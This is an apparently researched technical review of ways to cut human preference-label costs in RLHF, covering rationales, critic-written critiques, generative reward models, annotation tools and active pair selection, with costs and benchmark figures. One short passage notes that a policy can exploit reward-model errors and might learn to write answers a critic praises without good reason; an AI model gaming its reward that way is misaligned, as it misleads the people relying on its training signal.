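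The rationales probably teach the policy a few general standards, such as answering the question and leaving out everything else. The model that writes the rationales can already state these standards directly, whereas Bradley–Terry training has to infer them from thousands of labels. If this is right, a team could first try putting the standards in the prompt, which would be cheaper. Rationales should save far fewer labels where annotators want something that a language model wouldn't predict.

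### Critiques as input to a reward model

Ye and colleagues, who worked with the AI company Cohere, used written feedback in a different way. A language model, the critic, reads a prompt and one answer and writes a short paragraph on how helpful and correct the answer is. It sees neither the label nor the other answer, so its critique can contradict a wrong label. The researchers add each critique to the end of its answer and train the reward model on the longer texts:

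$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w, c_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l, c_l) - m\big)\Big]$$

Here $c_w$ and $c_l$ are the critiques of the chosen and rejected answers. A stronger annotator preference gives a larger margin $m$, which forces the two scores further apart.

Critiques can save labels because it is easier for a reward model to use a written judgment than to judge the answers itself. To rank the two answers about South Africa's president without a critique, the reward model must have learned who the president is. If the critique of "Jacob Zuma" states that he left office, the reward model only has to learn to associate such remarks with rejected answers, which it can do from a few thousand pairs.

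The drawback is that the reward model still needs critiques after it has been trained, because the critic has to comment on each answer before the reward model scores it. Training a policy on 500,000 sampled answers, for example, would take 500,000 critiques. At $0.001 to $0.01 each, they would cost $500 to $5,000, and generating them would slow the training down.

Unlike the rationale experiments, this one used human labels. The main dataset had 5,000 pairs from conversations with a chatbot, each labelled by one annotator. In 86.6% of them, the annotator rated the chosen answer only "slightly better". Ye and colleagues tried six critics and three starting points for the reward model. Two of the starting points, Llama 2 7B and Command 35B, are base models without preference training. The third, Command R, is a version of Command 35B that Cohere had already trained on a large amount of preference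 data.

The table shows the accuracy of the resulting reward models in per cent. The RewardBench figures are simple averages of its four categories. PandaLM is a set of 762 pairs that three people labelled independently.

| Critic | RewardBench, from Llama 2 7B | RewardBench, from Command 35B | RewardBench, from Command R | PandaLM, from Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 | 63.4 |
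| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 | 54.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 54.7 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 51.3 |

Critiques mostly helped the two base models, and better critics helped more. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo added 8.3 points for Llama 2 and 11.5 for Command 35B. Ye and colleagues report larger gains, of 16 and 14 points, but averaging their category scores doesn't give those numbers, whether the categories are weighted equally or by number of prompts.

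On Command R, the strongest starting point, five of the six critics lowered the RewardBench average. GPT-4 Turbo raised it by 0.9 points, but that gain disappears if every prompt counts equally. All six critics lowered accuracy on PandaLM, by 9 to 12 points, and GPT-4 Turbo lowered it the most. Most of these results are losses, although Ye and colleagues describe the result on strong models as a limited improvement.

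One likely reason is that Command R could already judge the answers, and the critiques interfered. Its earlier training had taught it to score answers without critiques, and 5,000 pairs may have been too few to learn the new format. The result matters because a team today would rarely train a reward model from a base model when open models with extensive preference training are available. Command R without critiques also did slightly better than Command 35B with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo (69.5% against 68.0%), so starting from a better model worked as well as using the best critic. Command R's earlier training also required preference data, but a team starting from the model wouldn't have to buy that data again.

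### How 5,000 pairs came to equal 200,000

Ye and colleagues trained more reward models from the Command 35B base model on 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs without critiques. From these results, they estimated how many ordinary pairs were needed to match each model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques. With critiques from Command R+, 5,000 pairs did as well as about 90,000 ordinary ones, a saving factor of 18. With critiques from Command R or Llama 2 70B, they matched about 62,000, a factor of 12. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, they beat 200,000, a factor of at least 40.

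The factor of 40 applies to the best critic, one starting model and one dataset size. It is a lower bound for that case, since the ordinary models never reached the same performance within the range tested. At $0.50 a label, the extra 195,000 labels would cost $97,500, while 10,000 critiques at a cent each cost $100. If the factor carried over to other settings, the method would be much cheaper than collecting more labels, even with the additional critiques needed to train a policy.

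The factor of 40 probably shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. Ye and colleagues also added critiques from Command R+ to the larger datasets, and these helped most between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs. The factor for these critiques fell from 18 at 5,000 pairs to roughly 1 at 200,000, where models with and without critiques scored about the same. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo's critiques only on the 5,000-pair dataset, so the factor of 40 is weak evidence of how much they would help a team that already has 50,000 labelled pairs.

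The ordinary models were also very poor at the start of the curve. On RewardBench, the Command 35B model trained on 5,000 pairs without critiques scored only 6.5 points better than guessing. In the chat category, which is supposed to be easy, it chose the right answer only 25% of the time. The best reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 averaged about 94%. A factor measured on models this weak may not apply to a model that is good enough to use.

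The effect of critiques also varied widely between tasks. On chat, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy from 25% to 38%. When the dataset grew to 10,000 pairs, chat accuracy rose to about 91%, so 5,000 more labels apparently helped chat far more than the best critiques did. Critiques from Command R+ had a more lasting effect on reasoning, putting the model more than 10 points ahead. A written critique can point out a bug in a program or a wrong step in a calculation, whereas a reward model that scores a response directly has to detect such errors without intermediate steps.

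The reward model with critiques received GPT-4 Turbo's assessment of every answer in RewardBench, while the model it was compared with received none, so it is unclear whose knowledge the test measures. Some of the 40-fold saving therefore comes from using a second, stronger model during the test rather than from better training data.

Ye and colleagues conclude that critiques do more than transfer knowledge from Command R+, the model that wrote them. When they asked Command R+ to score the test answers from 0 to 10 by itself, it got only 6.7% right on reasoning, compared with 81.4% for a reward model that read its critiques. But Command R+ did so badly mainly because it often gave both answers the same score, and the researchers counted every tie as an error. When it wrote a critique before each score, it broke some of the ties and got 36.9% right. Asking it directly which of the two answers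 was better would have been a fairer test of what it knew.

Ye and colleagues also did not train any policies with their reward models. They expect better reward models to produce better policies, but a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, as Stiennon and colleagues saw with summaries. Adding a critic gives the policy a second model to exploit, and it might learn, for example, to write answers that the critic praises without good reason.

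### Reward models that write their own critiques

Having a separate critic comment on every answer is cumbersome, so newer reward models write the critique themselves before giving a score or verdict. Critique-out-Loud (2024) and Critic-RM (2025) are early examples.

*MM-RLHF* (2025) describes such a design for models that handle images as well as text. One output layer writes a critique of the answer, and another reads the question, the answer and the critique and returns a score. During training, the scoring layer reads reference critiques so that it doesn't learn from the model's poor early ones. Performance did not improve significantly when the researchers trained the critique layer directly on annotators' concise notes, so they used enhanced versions of the notes instead. This suggests that the form of an explanation matters as well as its content.

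Other systems have no separate scoring layer. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), GenRM prompts a language model to say whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. Models that express their judgment in words like this are called generative reward models. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, which are more recent, reason at some length before they decide.

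Reinforcement learning has become the usual way to train models to explain preferences. For each labelled pair, the model writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict on which answer is better. A critique earns a reward if its verdict matches the label, and training makes the rewarded critiques more likely. Nobody has to supply explanations, but a one-bit label is then the only feedback on a whole paragraph of reasoning.

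The weakness of this method is that training rewards all correct verdicts equally, even those the model guessed. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half of the pairs and gets those right, and guesses on the other half. It will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will come with worthless reasoning.

Real models show a mismatch of about this size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with ones people wrote for the same pairs. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics, where a model can hardly guess the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to comfort a friend who has lost a job. The flawed critique describes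 one message as too sombre but does not mention that the other dismisses the friend's feelings.

These percentages may be somewhat too high because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each critique agreed with the human one, and a critique that gives a different but equally valid reason can fail that test. In a check on 49 critiques, this kind of comparison agreed with manual judgments about 92% of the time. Even so, a correct verdict is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound, so a machine-written critique that leads to the right label isn't a reliable record of why people preferred that answer.

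The proposed remedies reintroduce human input. Wang and colleagues gave critiques an extra reward for making the same main points as a human critique, if the verdict was also correct. In tests with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this worked better than rewarding the verdict alone. Human critiques are expensive, so the team trained a second model to predict the extra reward for pairs that have only a label.

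Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, developed this idea further. They used 60,000 labelled pairs, of which 12,000 also had human critiques. From these, a helper model learned to write a checklist of the points that a good critique of any given pair should make. It then scored the reward model's critiques on all the pairs:

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Here $m$ is the number of points the critique gets right, $u$ the number it leaves out and $e$ the number it gets wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores $6/9$, or 0.67. The score counts only if the critique's verdict matches the label.

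The checklist also helps with hard pairs. If every critique the model writes for a pair ends in the wrong verdict, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Li and colleagues then show the model the points that one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the label, and let it try again. A new critique that reaches the right verdict replaces the failed one, so the model can learn from the pair.

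The method beat training on verdicts alone across seven benchmarks with both base models tested, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. The finished reward model doesn't need the helper, so it avoids the running costs of an external critic. Some of the gain may still come from outside knowledge, because a separate teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into the checklists that the helper learned from.

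The gains don't show how many labels the method saves. All 60,000 pairs in *EnGRICH* have a label, which the method needs to check each verdict. To measure that saving, someone would have to train the verdict-only model on more and more labelled pairs until it caught up, as Ye and colleagues did with their simpler reward models.

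## Does it matter whether a model or the annotator writes the explanation?

Annotators can report why they preferred an answer, whereas a language model that writes the explanation for them has to guess. The model's explanation costs about a cent, while three minutes of an annotator's time cost $0.60, so human explanations are worth buying only if they contain information the model can't supply.

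### What a model can add to a label

Suppose a user asks for an email apologizing to a customer for a late delivery. One answer is three sentences long, and the other adds a paragraph offering the customer 20% off their next order. The annotator, who used to work in customer service, picks the shorter email because the user never mentioned a discount and the company may not want to give one. A language model given the two emails and the label writes that the shorter one is concise and direct.

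The guess is reasonable but wrong, and the error carries over to other pairs. If the next pair compares a long email without promises to a short one that promises a refund, this annotator will choose the long email, but a policy trained on the rationale will lean towards the short one.

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why a better model can't fully solve this problem. Processing data can't increase the information they contain about their source. Let $V$ be the annotator's real reason, $S$ the prompt with its two answers, $Z$ the label and $R$ the rationale. If the model sees only $S$ and $Z$ when it writes $R$, then

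$$I(V; R \mid S, Z) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. A reader who has the pair, the label, and all of the model's information about people in general learns nothing more about this annotator from the rationale.

For example, suppose that 70% of the people who choose the shorter email do so for its brevity, 20% for the discount and 10% for its tone. A model that estimates these shares exactly and always gives the most likely reason writes "brevity" in all 100 cases out of 100 and is right in 70. If it instead picks reasons at random in proportion to their shares, it is right in only 54 ($0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2$). Sampling more rationales doesn't help, because they all come from the same general knowledge.

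That general knowledge can still help train a policy by directing it to the few differences between the emails that people usually care about. This can work even if the same model writes the rationale and learns from it, as in the main experiment by Just and colleagues, because training on labels doesn't automatically draw on what the model has already learned about people.

A model can also make better guesses if it sees more of the annotator's choices. If the same person has rejected four other emails containing unrequested promises, the discount becomes the more likely reason. The inequality still holds, but it now applies to the annotator's whole record instead of one label. The model can use that record only if the dataset identifies who gave each label.

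### What does the theorem on rationales prove?

Just and colleagues support their method with a theorem about the generalization gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training pairs and on new pairs. They compare a model with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ra}}$, trained to predict the label from the pair and the rationale, with a model with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{un}}$, trained to predict it from the pair alone. For $n$ training pairs, the theorem gives

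$$\mathrm{gen}_{\mathrm{ra}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_{\mathrm{ra}};Z) + \delta + \eta_1\big)}, \qquad \mathrm{gen}_{\mathrm{un}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_{\mathrm{un}};Z) + I(\theta_{\mathrm{un}};S\mid Z)\big)}$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how widely the loss varies between pairs. $I(\theta;Z)$ measures how much the weights reveal about the training labels, and $I(\theta_{\mathrm{un}};S\mid Z)$ how much more they reveal about the training prompts and answers. The theorem relies on three conditions, in which $H$ stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits:

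- $H(R\mid Z) \le \eta_1$: the rationale contains little that a reader couldn't predict from the label.
- $H(Z\mid R) \le \eta_2$: the rationale nearly gives away the label.
- $I(\theta_{\mathrm{ra}};S\mid Z,R) \le \delta$: the trained model retains little about the pair beyond the label and the rationale.

Just and colleagues expect both models to learn about the same amount about the labels. In that case, the bound is lower with rationales whenever $\delta + \eta_1$ is smaller than $I(\theta_{\mathrm{un}};S\mid Z)$. If rationales cut the bracketed sum to a third, a third of the pairs gives the same guarantee, a saving factor of 3.

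But both formulas only give upper limits, so the gap with the smaller limit could still be the larger one. If one gap is at most 5 points and the other at most 10, the actual gaps could be 4 and 2. A small gap also doesn't mean a model is good, since the model may do equally badly on old and new pairs.

The condition on $\eta_1$ is very strict. A label contains at most one bit, so a rationale that satisfies the condition contains at most $1 + \eta_1$ bits. A rationale such as "The longer email offers a discount that nobody asked for" contains far more. In the proof, $R$ stands for all $n$ rationales together, so the unpredictable text in each one adds to $\eta_1$. Just and colleagues describe their justification of the condition on $\delta$ as partial.

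The most serious problem is that the theorem describes a different task from the one in the experiments. In the theorem, the model reads a rationale and predicts the label, whereas in rationale-enriched DPO, the policy sees which answer won and learns to write the rationale. If a rationale were only the winner's name, it would satisfy the first two conditions perfectly, and a model that copied the name would have a generalization gap of zero. But that model would be useless on a new pair, because nobody can write that rationale without already having the label.

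The paper's separate calculation of $I(Z;R\mid S)$, the information that a rationale provides about the label, has the same limitation. In the best case, the rationale always supports the winner and provides as much information as the label, which is already in the dataset.

The theorem does support the narrower claim that a model may need fewer labelled pairs if someone writes a short explanation of each pair without knowing its label, and the model can read such explanations for new pairs too. This setup is closer to the reward models that Ye and colleagues trained with critiques. The theorem does not show that a rationale written after the label is known saves labels, so the evidence for the threefold saving comes entirely from the experiment.

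### How often does a model find the annotator's complaint?

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, came close to measuring this. Crowdworkers read summaries of Reddit posts, written by an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, and described the most important shortcoming of each. The model then revised its summary. Crowdworkers judged that the revision fixed that shortcoming in 49.6% of cases when the model saw the feedback and in 30.8% when it didn't.

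So the model addressed the complaint about 60% as often without seeing it. Much of what people criticize is apparently predictable, but their feedback also contained information the model would not have inferred. The 30.8% only roughly measures how often the model guessed the complaint, because a revision can fix a fault by accident, and the model often failed to fix a fault even when the feedback described it. Current models would probably do better both with and without the feedback.

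Scheurer and colleagues also trained a model on the feedback. GPT-3 wrote five revisions of each summary, a language model picked the one that best followed the feedback, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 of the chosen revisions. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries reached 28.9%, a difference within sampling error.

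Ordinary comparisons worked better. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries of the same posts and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model. The chosen summaries beat those from every fine-tuned model. Combining the two methods gave a win rate of 50.8%, but in a separate evaluation. In this study, written feedback supplemented the comparisons but didn't replace them.

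Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000, or about $6 for each of the 6,398 posts in the dataset. For each post, the team collected a comparison, written feedback and an ideal summary.

The saving also depends on who writes the feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier paper from the same project, reported roughly human-level summaries from only 100 samples of feedback. In the larger study, a model trained on 100 samples did worse than the original model. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the feedback. They wrote it themselves for the earlier paper and often stated what the new summary should include, while the crowdworkers' comments in the larger study varied much more.

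### Human reasons in a model's words

A model can also elaborate on annotators' notes, as GPT-4o did for *MM-RLHF*, where people scored, ranked and explained answers. The table shows the accuracy of several versions of the reward model on 170 test pairs.

| What the reward model learned from or read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 75% |
| Labels and the annotators' notes | 79% |
| Labels and the notes as expanded by GPT-4o | 85% |
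| As above, with human notes on the test answers too | 93% |

With so few pairs, a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. The 10-point gain from expanded notes is more convincing. The researchers told GPT-4o to elaborate on the notes without adding speculation, so the reasons came from people and most of the wording from a model. By the data processing inequality, the expansion can't contain more information about the annotators than their notes, the labels and the answers. It can only make that information easier to learn, or add GPT-4o's general knowledge. Critiques that GPT-4o wrote without human notes would separate these two possibilities, but the comparison doesn't include any.

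The 93% figure has the same problem as the theorem. The same people ranked the test answers and wrote the notes on them, so the notes may simply reveal the ranking.

### Marks, features and edits

Annotators can give a reason without writing prose. In the email example, they could mark the sentence with the discount. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested this kind of feedback on questions that a model answers from supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and wrong or unverifiable facts, and noted missing information.

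The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. During reinforcement learning, the policy got a relevance reward after every phrase, a factual reward after every sentence and a completeness reward at the end. A bad phrase therefore lowered the reward where it occurred, whereas an ordinary reward model gives the whole answer one score.

The same workers also compared four answers to each question, which gave six pairs. Both tasks took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so this is a rare test of richer human feedback against ordinary human labels at equal cost. Writing a full answer takes longer, about 15 minutes.

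On 200 test questions, people preferred the policy trained on marked errors 61 times and the one trained on comparisons 49 times, with ties in the rest. That difference could be chance. The first policy had a clearer advantage in completeness, with 39 wins to 19. Only the policy trained on comparisons produced more irrelevant or repetitive text than the SFT model.

One reason may be that specific judgments are easier to learn. The reward model for completeness predicted human judgments on 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the reward model for overall preference. Separate rewards also let a team change its priorities without collecting new labels. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer length fell from 110 to 75, but the answers had more factual errors and omissions.

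These results come from a small policy, T5-large, on a task where workers could check each fact against a passage. The categories also have to suit the task. None of the three quite covers an unauthorized discount, so a team that writes emails would have to define its own categories.

A cheaper option is to have annotators pick a reason from a list, which researchers call feature feedback. Choosing one of eight equally likely features provides three bits of information, compared with at most one for the label. At $12 an hour, a choice that takes ten seconds costs about $0.03, so with $0.50 labels it breaks even at a saving factor of 1.07. But the list limits what annotators can report. If it offers "too long" but not "makes promises", the annotator in the email example may tick the wrong box.

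Edits show what a better answer would look like. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 regions worked on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. Some wrote feedback on how helpful an answer was, and others used that feedback to edit the answer. Using a second person is a useful check on the feedback, since vague feedback is hard to act on. The researchers used the data to train one model that gives feedback and another that edits. Both models run on new answers after training, so, like an external critic, they add compute whenever the system is used.

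### Tools that make judging easier

Some researchers keep the ordinary label but help annotators choose more carefully. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and Weinkauf (2025) built an interface that breaks both answers into individual claims. According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a language model extracts the claims, and the interface links related ones and shows keywords between the two columns. Annotators can select a keyword to see every claim about it, reorder the claims or open the full text before choosing an answer. In the email example, the discount would appear as a claim with no counterpart in the other answer.

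In a study with 160 participants, the interface improved accuracy by 5% on average and added 18 seconds per comparison, which costs $0.06 at $12 an hour. If accuracy rose from 75% to 80% and the errors were random, each label would be equivalent to 0.36 of a clean one instead of 0.25, a saving factor of 1.44. For a $0.50 label, that improvement is worth $0.22. However, a list of claims could hide tone and layout, and the language model could leave out an important claim.

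*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines judging with editing. An annotator reads an answer up to the first token that seems wrong, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from there. The annotator repeats this until the answer is good enough. Each correction also creates a preference pair, because the old and new versions are identical up to the corrected token.

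After *onPanda* went into regular use, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens in the answers that annotators accepted. Annotators picked 2.1% from the list and typed 0.9%. The answers therefore stay close to on-policy data, unlike answers that people rewrite by hand. In a controlled test, answers made with *onPanda* had 0.9% higher perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model) than the model's own answers, while rewritten answers had 36% higher perplexity.

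That test involved three annotators and 21 prompts asking for image descriptions. The median time was 330 seconds with *onPanda*, 336 for ranking four answers and 681 for rewriting one. Ranking sometimes took much longer, so the averages in the table below are a better guide to total time. The annotators also rated *onPanda* the least demanding, at 3.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for ranking and 6.8 for rewriting, but three people are too few to show how others would rate it. Each method also ran on a different platform, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the difference.

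| Study | What the annotator does | Time per prompt | Cost at $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Compares four answers in six pairs | 6 min | $1.20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Marks errors in one answer | 6 min | $1.20 |
| *MM-RLHF*, long questions | Scores, ranks and explains several answers | Over 8 min | Over $1.60 |
| Yang and colleagues | Ranks four answers | 11.4 min | $2.28 |
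| Yang and colleagues | Rewrites one answer | 11.9 min | $2.37 |
| Yang and colleagues | Corrects tokens in one answer | 8.6 min | $1.72 |

Token correction gave 7.4 pairs per prompt at about $0.23 per pair, while ranking gave six at $0.38. But the corrected pairs compare versions of a single answer, so a policy may learn less from them than from the same number of comparisons between independent answers. The controlled test measured annotation time and answer quality, not how well a policy learns from the pairs.

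### Can people's stated reasons be trusted?

People don't always know why they prefer something, and when asked they may invent a plausible reason. The annotator who rejected the discount might say "too long" because it is the first thing that comes to mind. The team would then pay $0.60 for the same wrong explanation it gets from the model for $0.01.

The annotation studies give some reason for confidence, at least in specific judgments. Wu and colleagues found that workers rarely marked exactly the same words but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained errors. They agreed more on each type of error than on which of two answers was better. If the marks had been arbitrary, agreement would have been low. But agreement doesn't prove that the marked errors determine people's preferences, since annotators could share the same stock justifications.

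The order of the task may also help, because someone who marks errors in a single answer, unlike someone who explains a choice, has no earlier decision to defend. Another person can also check a marked factual error, but nobody can check in the same way whether an email's tone was really the reason for a choice.

Even honest reasons may not fully explain a choice. Yeh and colleagues found that annotators who see the same strengths and faults may still weigh them differently. A list of reasons doesn't show those weights, so the team still needs labels to estimate them.

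The best test of a stated reason is whether it predicts the same person's other choices. For example, an annotator who objects to unrequested promises in one email should also reject them in others. A team could collect reasons for a few hundred pairs and check whether they improve predictions on pairs that the same annotators labelled without explaining. It should run the same test with machine-written reasons, since they are cheaper.

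On ordinary pairs, the model's explanations may be almost as accurate as the annotators'. If the model guesses the right reason 70% of the time and annotators report it 80% of the time, asking annotators about every pair yields 10 more correct reasons per 100 pairs. At $0.60 per explanation, each additional correct reason costs $6, as much as 12 new labels. It makes more sense to ask only when the model finds several reasons almost equally likely, or when the label contradicts its prediction. Showing annotators the model's guesses would save more time, but some would accept a suggestion just because it sounds reasonable, so the team should also collect some reasons without suggestions.

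## Does choosing which pairs to label reduce the number of labels needed?

A team that buys 10,000 new labels also has to decide which pairs of answers its annotators will compare. Teams usually pair answers at random. In active learning, a model trained on the labels collected so far picks the next pairs, in the hope that 10,000 well-chosen labels will align a language model as well as 30,000 or 60,000 random ones.

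The evidence is split. *ActiveUltraFeedback* beat random choice with a sixth of the labels, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage over random choice.

### How the loop works

*ActiveUltraFeedback* takes about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback in batches of 64 and repeats the same steps for each batch:

1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
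2. A reward model estimates the reward of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers to each prompt.
4. A judge labels the pair. In the experiments, this was Qwen 3 235B, a large open model that scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities.
5. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The uncertainty estimate comes from an ensemble of twenty small networks, which all use features from a frozen open reward model with four billion parameters. Each network starts from different random weights, and training keeps pulling it back towards them. The networks' predictions are therefore close together for answers similar to those already labeled, and further apart for unfamiliar ones. The average prediction is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation, multiplied by 1 or 2, is the error bar.

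### Which pair does each rule pick?

Suppose the prompt is again the request for an email apologizing for a late delivery, and the reward model has scored four answers:

| Answer | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A: short apology | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B: slightly longer apology | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| C: apology with an offer of a discount | 0.2 ± 1.5 | −1.3 to 1.7 |
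| D: email that blames the courier | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.8 to −0.6 |

"Greatest uncertainty" can mean that the label is hardest to predict or that the estimated chance of one answer beating the other is least precise. A and B are almost tied, with the Bradley–Terry model giving A a 55% chance of winning. Uncertainty sampling, a long-established rule, picks pairs like this because their labels are hard to predict. But the reward model's estimates for A and B are already fairly precise, while those for C and D are much less so. C's chance of beating D is 33% if C is at the bottom of its range and D at the top, and 97% in the opposite case. InfoMax picks C and D because it chooses the pair for which this chance varies most.

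Thompson sampling draws a random value from each answer's range of plausible rewards and picks the answer with the highest value, so an answer with a wide, uncertain range sometimes gets tested. Double Thompson sampling does this twice to pick two different answers. In the example, it always picks A and B, because C's best plausible reward is no higher than A's worst. This suits the method's purpose, which is to find the best answer.

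*ActiveUltraFeedback* introduced two rules that aim for a large quality gap instead. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest answer from one set of draws and the lowest from another. It would pick A and D about 69% of the time, B and D 24% of the time, and a pair that includes C the remaining 7%. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one answer's range to the bottom of the other's, without random draws. For A and D that gap is 2.3 + 1.8 = 4.1, just ahead of B and D at 4.0.

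Labelling A and D would add little information because the reward model already gives A a 96% chance of winning. The label carries about 0.24 bits, compared with 0.99 bits for A and B. If people labelled 100 such pairs at $0.50 each, about four labels would contradict the prediction, so each contradiction would cost $12.50. The argument for labelling these pairs anyway is that DPO learns better from two clearly different answers, even when the label is easy to predict.

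### Results with answers from 30 models

The researchers built a separate dataset with each rule, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on each dataset, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model. They tested the policies on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (precise instructions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval 2. The table gives gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, so +0.046 means 4.6 points. The DPO mean is the average gain across the four policy tests.

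| How the pair was chosen | DPO mean | RewardBench 2 | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | +0.037 | +0.295 | +0.030 | +0.039 | +0.025 | +0.055 |
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | +0.077 | +0.024 | +0.028 | +0.056 |
| Best of four random answers, with another of the four | +0.036 | +0.287 | +0.072 | +0.037 | −0.001 | +0.039 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | +0.289 | +0.022 | −0.016 | +0.150 |
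| Large and small Qwen model, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 | +0.316 | +0.055 | +0.047 | +0.130 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | +0.020 | +0.011 | +0.019 | +0.018 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | +0.037 | +0.011 | +0.034 | +0.013 |
| MaxMinLCB, another search for the best answer | +0.016 | +0.230 | +0.027 | +0.015 | +0.017 | +0.006 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | +0.259 | +0.055 | +0.050 | +0.143 |
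| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | +0.281 | +0.040 | +0.025 | +0.137 |

For DPO, the gap rules clearly beat random selection. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, so the rules needed at most a sixth as many labels. When the selection was repeated with five random seeds, the average gains were +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, more than twice the +0.046 for random pairs. Both rules also at least doubled the gain from random selection on three other collections of prompts. Much of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, but without it DRTS still averages +0.083, compared with +0.036 for random selection.

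The older rules did worse than random choice, perhaps because they paired answers that the judge scored similarly. Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers but paired them with each other, so the chosen answers averaged 4.86 out of 5 and the rejected ones 4.58. InfoMax mostly picked erratic small models, and its chosen and rejected answers averaged 3.67 and 3.16. With DRTS, the averages were 4.75 and 1.97.

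It is less clear that the labels were responsible for the gain. The best DPO result in the table, +0.137, used no labels. Each pair contained an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the larger model's answer marked as preferred. This works because the larger model's answer is usually better. Since a team can get that result without labels, beating random choice with a method that needs 10,000 of them does not show that they were worth buying.

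The choice of training algorithm mattered as much as the choice of pairs. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, random pairs gave +0.166, more than DRTS achieved with DPO, while DeltaUCB gave +0.175 and DRTS +0.181. With IPO, another variant, random pairs gave +0.123, DeltaUCB +0.126 and DRTS +0.158. The gap rules still reached their best results with fewer pairs, but a team that labels the whole set gains much less from them than the DPO results would lead it to expect.

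### Reward models gain less

Reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. This reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1.5, though that estimate may be too high. Averaged over five seeds, the active selection methods DRTS and DeltaUCB scored +0.277 and +0.282 on RewardBench 2, about the same as the +0.278 from a single run with random pairs.

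Tuning may explain why the results in the main table are better. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the ones that did best on these benchmarks, while random choice has no such settings to tune. But DeltaUCB beat random choice on RewardBench 2 with all four collections of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.061. A small real advantage is plausible, but it would be far less than a factor of 6.

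InfoMax scored slightly higher than random choice for reward models (+0.297) and much lower for DPO. The unlabelled Qwen pairs were the best for DPO and by far the worst for reward models. A reward model has to rank many kinds of answers, so it benefits from varied pairs, but the Qwen pairs always compare answers from the same two models. A team therefore has to decide between training a reward model and using DPO before it chooses a selection rule, which is a problem if it wants to reuse the labels later.

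Active selection also adds a compute cost. Generating 30 answers to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, that is $3,000, or $0.05 per prompt. With human labels at $0.50 each, active selection saves money if it cuts the number of labels needed by more than a factor of 1.1. With AI labels at $0.01 each, that factor rises to about 6, so generating the answers would use up most of the saving.

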